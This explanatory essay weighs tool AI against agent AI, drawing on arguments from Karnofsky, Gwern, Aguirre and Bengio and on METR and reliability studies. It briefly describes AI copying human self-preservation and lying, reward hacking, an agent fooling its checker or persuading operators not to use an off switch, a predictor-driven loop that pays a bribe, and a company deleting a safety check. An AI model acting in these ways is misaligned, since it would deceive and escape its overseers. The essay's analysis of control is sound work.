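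Suppose a firm's AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one. The reviews take about 83 hours, so the firm needs more than ten people working eight-hour days. If the AI spends one second on each recommendation, all 1,000 take about 17 minutes. Doubling the AI's speed would save about 8 minutes, whereas dropping the reviews would save 83 hours of staff time.

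If reviewers cost $30 an hour, each review costs $2.50. It is worth that cost if

p × q × L > $2.50,

where p is the chance that a recommendation is harmful, q is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one, and L is the loss it would cause. If 1 per cent of recommendations are harmful and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, review is worthwhile when a harmful recommendation would cost more than about $313. If a better AI makes only a tenth as many mistakes, the figure rises to $3,125. The firm then has good reason to stop reviewing orders for bandages but not doses of chemotherapy.

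If a harmful recommendation could cause a $1 million loss, review would be worth its cost even if only one recommendation in 320,000 was harmful. This assumes reviewers would still catch 80 per cent of the harmful ones, but a person who reviews 96 recommendations a day would see one about once every 13 years, and few people could stay alert for that long. Review is most useful when mistakes are costly, hard to reverse and common enough that reviewers keep looking for them.

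Reviewers can also make the result worse by overruling good advice. In advanced chess, people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Human players now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

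A firm could review only the riskiest 50 of its 1,000 daily recommendations, which would take about four hours a day. Something would have to pick out those 50, however, and the system would carry out the other 950 without approval, making it an agent for most of its work. Organisations could still leave their largest decisions to people without much disadvantage. A hospital board that makes ten major decisions a year, for example, can spend a week on each. This supports Drexler's claim that competition gives organisations little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

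Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Karnofsky had considered a version of this argument in which programmers release an agent to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, so the remedy was security to stop them. Under the economic argument, agents could spread without such recklessness if many ordinary managers notice that a review costs more than it saves.

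The same pressure can change a tool gradually. Gwern points out that Google almost certainly tests versions of Google Maps on its users to get them to use it more. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic, and Google collects data on the result. Google Maps is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense for each driver, who decides whether to take a route. But to residents of a town whose side streets fill with diverted cars, it looks more like an agent with a goal they can't see.

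### The advantage of choosing what to learn

Gwern's second argument is that agents become more capable than tools because they can choose their own data and computations. This argument would apply even if people could review every recommendation instantly and for free.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a vaccine spoils. If it plans every test in advance, it needs about 1,000 of them, one for each tenth of a degree. If a system can choose each test after seeing the previous result, it can start at 50 degrees and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs only 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ is slightly more than 1,000. For simple problems like this, if ε is the tolerable error, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε when they are fixed in advance, but only to log(1/ε) when the system chooses each one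 based on earlier results.

Gwern finds similar gains at many levels of AI. A model can focus on the most informative part of an image, spend longer on difficult questions, or select more examples of whatever it gets wrong. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could try moves that people had never made and learn from the results.

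Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can always match the best tool. An agent can choose to only report, and so match the tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof is about capability, so it doesn't show that the agent would be equally safe.

The weak point in the second argument is Gwern's broad notion of an action. A program that decides which part of an image to examine is making a choice, but it isn't spending money or moving anything. It could make millions of such choices and then report its conclusion to a person, who would decide what to do. By Karnofsky's definition, it would still be a tool. AlphaGo's practice games also took place entirely inside computers. These examples show that capable AI will probably make many choices of its own while it calculates, but they don't show that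 it has to act in the world.

The argument is stronger when the data can come only from acting in the world. Someone has to warm the vaccine, and a tool can't do that. Karnofsky answered that a tool could explain which data it needed and why, and a person could collect it. That would be easy for 10 tests, but with 100,000 small experiments, waiting for people would again slow the work, and a laboratory that let its AI run the equipment would learn much faster. Karnofsky suggested that people could give a tool a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data, then remove particular human reviews once experience had shown they were unnecessary. Each removal might be sensible, but a laboratory that kept removing reviews would eventually turn its tool into an agent.

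## Are today's AI systems tools or agents?

Many of today's AI systems fall between a tool and an agent. A programmer can ask a coding assistant to suggest a change, to make the change after getting approval, or to work alone for hours and report back. The same language model can do all three. Several researchers have therefore proposed ways to describe how agentic a system is, instead of classifying each one as either a tool or an agent.

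### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. These are the degree to which it can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), affects the world with no person in between (directness of impact), acts as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on one another over time or predicts far ahead (long-term planning).

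Here is roughly how three kinds of product compare:

| | Route planner | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underspecification** | Low: engineers wrote the rule for scoring routes | High: users can ask for almost anything | High: the user describes a fault and the agent looks for the cause |
| **Directness of impact** | Low: the driver decides | Low: the reader decides | High, unless a person approves each command |
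| **Goal-directedness** | High: it looks for the fastest route | Moderate: its training favours answers that people like | High: it keeps working until the software passes its tests |
| **Long-term planning** | Moderate: each turn depends on the one before | Low: it replies and stops | High: it may take hundreds of connected steps |

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents depends almost entirely on how directly a system affects the world. His example of a tool, a route planner, is more goal-directed than a chatbot.

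*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A system that can only make moves in a simulated game scores low, one that influences the world through people scores higher, and one that moves physical objects scores higher still.

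| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is the most autonomous of these systems and can do the most physical damage, but it can only drive. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5, though its moves affect only a board game. The scores are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say researchers still need consistent ways to measure these properties.

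*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by what the user still has to do. Its example is a user who wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

1. As an **operator**, the user plans the report and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of an article.
2. As a **collaborator**, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
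3. As a **consultant**, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an **approver**, the user steps in only when the agent needs a password or permission for an important action.
5. As an **observer**, the user can watch the agent or switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, while a simple one with access only to a calculator can run unattended. But the level of autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. An agent that could do something harmful after one careless click of approval would be about as risky as one that needed no approval.

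*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if full autonomy means that nobody can redirect the agent. But a user who starts a coding agent and goes to lunch is only an observer until they return, even if the software lets them intervene.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, such as writing code that passes its tests.

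After this training, the model still only produces text. It can act once developers connect it to an ordinary program that treats some of that text as commands. Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to fix a website that shows the wrong prices.

1. The program sends the model the request and a list of commands it can use.
2. The model produces a command to open the file that calculates prices.
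3. The program opens the file and sends its contents back to the model, along with everything so far.
4. The model produces a correction and a command to test the website.
5. The program makes the correction, runs the test and sends back the result. If the test fails, the model tries again.

This is a practical version of Tallinn's "master" program from 2011. A developer can turn the agent back into a tool without changing the model, by having the program display the correction instead of making it.

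Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that additions such as memory and better reasoning can greatly change a system's profile. Memory lets a model pursue a goal for longer, and better reasoning helps it get past obstacles without human guidance.

The loop helps little if the model makes too many mistakes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish only 37 per cent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish 90 per cent. A model that seems only slightly better in conversation can therefore be a much better agent, particularly if it also learns to notice and correct its mistakes.

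### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of progress towards agents is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has AI agents attempt it, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 3 hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, so it doesn't mean that the agent itself runs for 12 hours.

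Lee (2026) summarises the results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

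Other problems mainly affect the long tasks. METR (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January update, but had measured how long people took on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the improvement from GPT-4 to o1 look less impressive, but not the improvement since o1.

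A more basic objection is that the tasks are too unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks involve penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That may be fair as a criticism of employment forecasts, but the graph is good evidence that AI can complete much longer software tasks than it could in 2023.

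METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

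Records of everyday work suggest shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their employees' use of AI. He calculated that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

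Part of this gap comes from how each source measures human time. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even if this difference explained a factor of ten, the tests would still overstate the horizon three- or fourfold. Agents in these companies therefore seem considerably less capable in everyday work than in tests, but probably not by a factor of 40.

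### Assistants that speed up research

Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of the company's research and development by August 2026. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company and published its findings in November. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But human researchers were still in control, and much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant.

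AI can therefore have a large effect while people still direct the work, though the size of that effect is uncertain. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

When agents do research alone, they seem to be good value for small improvements and poor value for large ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment, based on a public contest, in which METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to speed up the training of a language model. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved training speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend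 about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. Even the best agent became worse value than a person once the budget passed about $3,300.

### Can people rely on agents?

The same AI system could be an excellent tool and a poor agent, because a system that can complete a task may still fail the next time it tries. Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of writing a good reply to a customer, and each attempt is independent. If an employee asks for five drafts and picks one, there is a 99.97 per cent chance that at least one is good. If the system answers five customers by itself, the chance that every reply is good is 33 per cent.

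*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted general assistant tasks, such as finding information online, and simulated airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and deliberately made some of the software fail.

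The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. The score is designed to measure consistency separately from ability, because people can plan around an agent that always fails at the same thing.

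Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Most models handled software failures well, but many still did worse when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

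Recent models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on the general tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. The newest models also broke fewer of the airline's rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which an airline would want a person to catch.

Narayanan and Kapoor both worked on this study, and its results fit their view that AI will spread slowly. The measurements don't depend on that view, but they cover only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each. Other setups might make the same models more reliable. The researchers also chose how to combine their measures into an overall score, and a different choice could change the trend.

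Rabanser and colleagues conclude that a system needs to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers could review the code before using it. A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time but fails unpredictably might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

### Was Karnofsky right?

In 2012, Karnofsky said that people should, by default, picture very advanced AI working as a tool. This was a good forecast for the first chatbots. ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject, but it took no action beyond replying. According to Rodriguez, Claude couldn't even look things up on the internet in late 2023. Many people who feared agents had not expected a system to become so general while doing so little by itself.

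But these chatbots worked differently from the tool Karnofsky had described, which would score possible actions and show the user how it had reached its conclusion. A chatbot can explain its answer, but it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, so the explanation may not describe how it computed the answer.

The forecast began to fail in 2024. Anthropic enabled Claude 3.5 to move a cursor and click on a computer screen, and OpenAI followed with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. By late 2025, Anthropic said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole messaging app. In 2026, AI companies are deliberately building agents and using them in their own research, so "tool" is no longer the default description of the most advanced AI.

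Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate the calculation from the action, since the same model can still serve as a tool. But he wrongly expected developers to mostly keep the two separate. A defender could reply that he was forecasting how artificial general intelligence would work, and that nobody has clearly built it yet. For that forecast to come true, though, developers would now have to go back to mostly building tools.

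Gwern, arguing from economics, better predicted the direction of development. Once models could use software, companies quickly began selling agents that needed less supervision. But he underestimated how valuable human review would be in the meantime. In advanced chess, people eventually made the computer's play worse, whereas programmers who reviewed AI's code made an unreliable product useful enough to sell. He did allow for this, since he expected people to prefer agents unless they were "considerably worse" than tools. The reliability results suggest that agents are often still considerably worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

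His other argument, that agents would become more intelligent because they could choose their own data and computations, has a mixed record. Language models acquired their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had written, without choosing their data or experimenting in the world. Gwern had called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but he expected it to be the best available way to learn to control something complex. Developers have since used it to make models much better at coding and mathematics.

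This kind of learning depends on a good measure of success. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Agents may therefore take over much of programming while people still decide which programs are worth writing.

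## Could advanced AI be kept a tool on purpose?

The forecast that advanced AI would remain a tool has mostly failed, but people could still decide to keep it one. They would need a rule about which systems count as tools, a way to stop companies from breaking it, and tools good enough that people would accept doing without agents.

### Leaving out one of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes such a rule. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People are so effective because they combine all three, and a system that did the same could replace them entirely. He would forbid systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three and allow most others. The table follows his chapter *Engineering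 the future*, except for the last example.

| What the system has | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions | Allowed |
| Generality only | A small language model | Allowed |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo | Allowed |
| Two of the three | An "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no action | Allowed, with major efforts to manage the risk |
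| All three, at or above the level of the best humans | A system that could run any company by itself | Forbidden until people know how to make it safe |

These three properties come in degrees, so someone would have to decide how much of each is too much. A coding agent that works alone for hours already has a good deal of all three.

Where a permitted system has some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee that it will stay within set limits. The guarantee would include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove much more. But a proof covers only what someone can state mathematically. It might show that a switch stops a program, though it would be much harder to prove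 that the program will never persuade its operator not to use the switch.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls an AI system a tool if people control it, even if it acts by itself. Critics reply that he has only renamed safe AI, because an agent that people controlled would count as a tool. They are right about the term, but Tegmark also demands something that Narayanan and Kapoor do not. Before releasing a system, companies would have to give a quantitative guarantee that they can control it, as makers of aircraft and medicines have to show that their products are safe. The developers of today's largest models would struggle to provide that guarantee.

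### Enforcing the rule

Aguirre would enforce the rule mainly by controlling computing power. Companies would measure and report the computing they used to train and run AI, and governments would cap both. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies and have them build security features into the chips.

A fixed cap would become less effective over time. If better algorithms kept halving the computing needed to train a model every eight months, after four years a company could train a model without exceeding the cap that would have needed 64 times as much computing when the cap began. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more companies. A cap also limits intelligence and speed more directly than autonomy, since a program that lets a model act can be very short.

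Liability rules deal with autonomy better. Under Aguirre's proposal, developers who combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from strict liability.

Suppose an agent would earn a company $50 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Strict liability would cost the company $100 million a year on average, so it would do better to sell the tool. But a company worth $2 billion can't pay more than $2 billion in damages, so its average cost would be at most $20 million a year and it would do better to sell the agent. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, unless governments also require insurance or cap what companies can build.

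### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks people would lose little by keeping AI a tool. Physicists and biologists already exist, so AI can help them without replacing them, and some of the most capable systems, such as those that model scientific data, are narrow. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and considers this a real drawback. But he argues that people can build a more autonomous AI later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster. This argument is strong for anyone who expects to be alive later, but it offers less to someone who will die of a disease that a faster route might have cured.

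In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published a scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers in which people get many of the benefits they expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI) through controllable systems that assist them and have little agency of their own. According to the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the scenario runs to 2035 and is neither a prediction nor an endorsement. Thirteen people contributed interviews or feedback, including employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

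A reader commenting on Foresight's launch post quoted a passage saying that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a tool AI future, "at least for the near term". He was surprised, because only 1 of 39 people in a survey he had run on the same forum supported banning AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution, which would leave people free to build AGI when they were better prepared. This fits Aguirre's argument for waiting, and suggests that many people who like the idea of tool AI would not support a permanent rule.

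### A scientist without goals

Aguirre's rule allows a system to be both general and highly intelligent if it doesn't act by itself. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, leads work on the most developed plan for building such a system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) attribute these risks to the way companies train current models. A model that imitates people may copy their wish to survive and their lying, and reinforcement learning may reward it for results its developers never intended. The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would be designed to explain the world without trying to change it.

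Scientist AI has two parts:

1. A **world model** proposes theories of what causes what. It gives each theory a weight according to how well it explains the data and how simple it is.
2. An **inference machine** takes a question and a possible answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories.

The weight of a theory is proportional to

2^(−L) × P(data | theory),

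where L is the length of the theory in bits and P(data | theory) is how likely the data would be if the theory were true. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a longer theory has to explain the data better to compete.

Neither part is meant to have goals. Training rewards the system only for explaining a fixed set of data. Each question has one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it can't pursue a plan across them. Unlike a language model trained to imitate text, it treats "someone wrote that the drug is safe" as a different statement from "the drug is safe", and can explain the first by the writer's ignorance or dishonesty.

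Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI to help researchers and to check what AI agents propose to do. Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent proposes to buy a cheap batch of an antibiotic. Scientist AI's world model has three theories about the batch. The first two explain the supplier's records equally well, but the second is one bit longer, so it gets half the weight. The third is as short as the first but makes the records only a sixth as likely.

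| Theory | Weight | Chance of serious harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The batch is sound | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Poor storage has weakened it | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| It is contaminated | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Average over the theories** | | | **0.0566** |

If the hospital blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, it blocks this purchase, because the average is 5.66 per cent. An AI that relied on only the most likely theory would put the chance at 0.1 per cent and allow the purchase. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes this error likely, because a model can score just as well by relying on one explanation as by taking several into account.

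Scientist AI could also suggest which experiment would best distinguish between the theories, and a person could carry it out. Suppose a laboratory test always passes uncontaminated batches and misses 2 per cent of contaminated ones. If the batch passes, the average risk falls to about 0.8 per cent and the hospital can buy it.

But the check works only if the world model includes the right theory. If contamination were left out, the other two theories would have weights of two thirds and one third, the average would be about 0.7 per cent, and the purchase would go ahead. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no system can search every possible theory. They would start with all the theories that human scientists have proposed, and train a neural network to approximate the average. As of early 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised problems with short theories.

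The plan also requires the checker to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a cleverer agent could fool it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone with such a checker would use the untrusted agent. One answer is that other people will build agents anyway, so somebody will have to check them.

### The safety case

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio co-leads, is developing Scientist AI. Its main result so far is mathematical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely it is that training would produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They require that training never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Under further assumptions, they prove that

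P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If all the predictors that could exist before training were sorted into groups whose members fit the training objective equally well, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

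The proof doesn't supply these numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many misleading answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 20 wrong safety judgements, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of getting all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. They argue that C is small because nothing in training favours the few predictors that happen to make those mistakes.

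But mistakes are often not independent. If the data contained no sign of a hazard, the predictor could misjudge all 20 questions for the same reason. The safety case doesn't cover this, because it compares the predictor with the best conclusion anyone could draw from the available data, and that conclusion may be wrong. It also assumes that software can reliably sort raw text into facts and claims, but it only describes what that software must do and doesn't provide it.

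LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the safety case, describes it as a formal argument that depends on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The safety case is therefore a reason to build and test the system, but it can't yet show that a large version would be safe or as useful as an agent.

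### A short program can turn the tool into an agent

Even a system that only produces probabilities can drive an agent, through a loop like Tallinn's "master" program. Suppose a company wants to win a government contract and writes this one:

1. Have a language model list 50 possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely the company would be to win after each one.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
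4. Add the result to the next question and start again.

The predictor still has no goal and no memory, but the program supplies both. If bribing an official would raise the chance of winning from 60 to 70 per cent, an honest predictor will report that, and the program will pay the bribe. A more accurate predictor would make the agent more effective. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues described how a predictor can be turned into an agent in this way and warned that a user might do it without meaning to.

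They reply that the same predictor can check each step. Before the program acts, the predictor would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm, and the program would have to stop if the estimate was above a limit. The predictor doesn't share the program's goal, so it has no incentive to hide the harm, which is an advantage over asking an agent to judge its own plan.

The limit has to apply to the whole plan, though, because small risks add up over many steps. Keeping the total risk of 100 actions below 1 per cent would require a limit of about 0.01 per cent on each action and a predictor accurate enough to tell such small risks apart.

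A company could also delete the check. Technical design can't prevent this if the company has its own copy of the predictor, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security, laws and treaties. Aguirre's rule would forbid the finished agent if it had all three properties, even if each part was legal on its own. But inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a short program on a customer's computer. A cap on the computing used to run AI would help mainly by limiting how many steps such a program could take and how fast.

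With the check in place, the system is a supervised agent. LawZero is researching ways to build agents on top of Scientist AI, so its plan may make agents safer instead of replacing them.

### Agents may outcompete tools

AI tools are at a disadvantage wherever the delay of waiting for a person outweighs the benefit. Aguirre would use the law to change that balance, but the law would also have to bind rivals in other countries.

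Tegmark argues that countries have no reason to race for AGI. If nobody can control it, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else, so each country should prefer controllable tools even if its rival doesn't. *Keep the Future Human* makes a similar argument and suggests that the United States instead fund an Apollo programme for secure, trustworthy AI.

Whether a government should agree depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the government values dominance at 100, a stand-off in which both countries have only tools at 50, domination by its rival at −100, and loss of control at −1,000. If the rival sticks to tools, building AGI is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below about 4.5 per cent.

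If the rival is certain to build AGI otherwise, a government that stands aside gets −100 if the rival keeps control and −1,000 if it doesn't. A government that builds AGI first gets 100 if it keeps control and −1,000 if it doesn't. Racing then looks better at any risk of losing control short of certainty, unless the race itself makes that loss more likely. Hurried developers would probably take more risks, which supports Tegmark's case, but a government that trusted its own engineers more than its rival's might not be persuaded.

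Tegmark's argument is therefore much stronger if each country can verify that the other has stopped. Aguirre's system for counting chips and computing could help with this verification. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end such a race, and they hope countries will agree more easily if safer systems can provide most of the benefits of AI. That would require tools good enough to make agents less tempting, but AI companies are currently putting far more effort into agents.

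### Predictions can influence what they predict

A predictor that takes no action can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose a drug has a 10 per cent chance of running short. Hospitals ignore any forecast below 50 per cent, but a higher one makes them stock up, which raises the chance to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 99 per cent would both be correct. Like Gwern's oracle, a system that learned to maximise its long-run accuracy would have an incentive to forecast 99 per cent and so cause the shortage.

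The 2025 plan for Scientist AI deals with this by asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In this example the answer would be 10 per cent, and publishing it would do no harm. But if even a 10 per cent warning made some hospitals stock up, the forecast would be wrong as soon as they read it.

In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. Separate software, which people can inspect, then chooses a forecast that would prove correct if published, preferring safer ones. If there is no such forecast, it picks one that comes close. Somebody still has to choose which future to encourage, but they do so openly instead of leaving the choice to the predictor.

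This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, provided that developers follow the training rule strictly. The rule forbids them to choose between versions of the predictor based on how well each did after release, which companies routinely do with other software. If a company kept whichever version brought in the most customers, it would be selecting predictors for their effects on people, even if each version had learned only from fixed data.

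### Misuse and monopoly

An obedient tool with no goals could still help someone do terrible things. Today, a person who wants to make a chemical weapon has to find chemists and persuade them to break the law. Aguirre warns that a powerful tool could offer the same skill to many more people and obey them completely. Scientist AI could refuse to give answers it judged too dangerous, but LawZero's safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

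Aguirre would restrict which models companies can release for anyone to copy and modify, because users can usually remove the safeguards. Tegmark compares the most dangerous tools to plastic explosives, which are controllable but which governments don't let everyone buy. These restrictions would leave the strongest tools with a few companies and governments. Publishing models openly would spread the technology, but Aguirre doubts it would do much to spread power. Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate computer operating systems, even though free alternatives exist.

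Aguirre would rather share the control and the profits. Governments or non-profits could develop some of the tools, companies could pay the people whose data they use, and a public fund could own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. The Foresight scenario includes similar funds. He also wants AI assistants to have a legal duty to put their users' interests first, as a lawyer must for a client.

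Dividends would help people who lost their jobs, but wouldn't give them a say in how the tools were used. Enforcement could concentrate power further, since whoever administered a cap on computing would decide who could exceed it. A government that exempted its own armed forces or intelligence agencies could build systems it forbade to everyone else.

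## Which risks do the tool and agent framings show, and which do they hide?

People who see AI as a tool look for the causes of harm in the choices of its users, developers and owners. They ask whether a user meant harm and whether the developer tested the product properly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of poor testing. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to send it more than a handful of messages. Google seems not to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before releasing it.

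Who owns a tool matters even when the tool works well. If every hospital in a region uses one company's model to read scans, the company can raise its price or withdraw the product, and the hospitals may no longer have enough trained staff to read scans without it.

### Do people check what AI tells them?

If a person is supposed to judge an AI system's advice, safety depends on how well they judge it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

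Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 people. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly programmed the chatbot to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Futurism reports that participants who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

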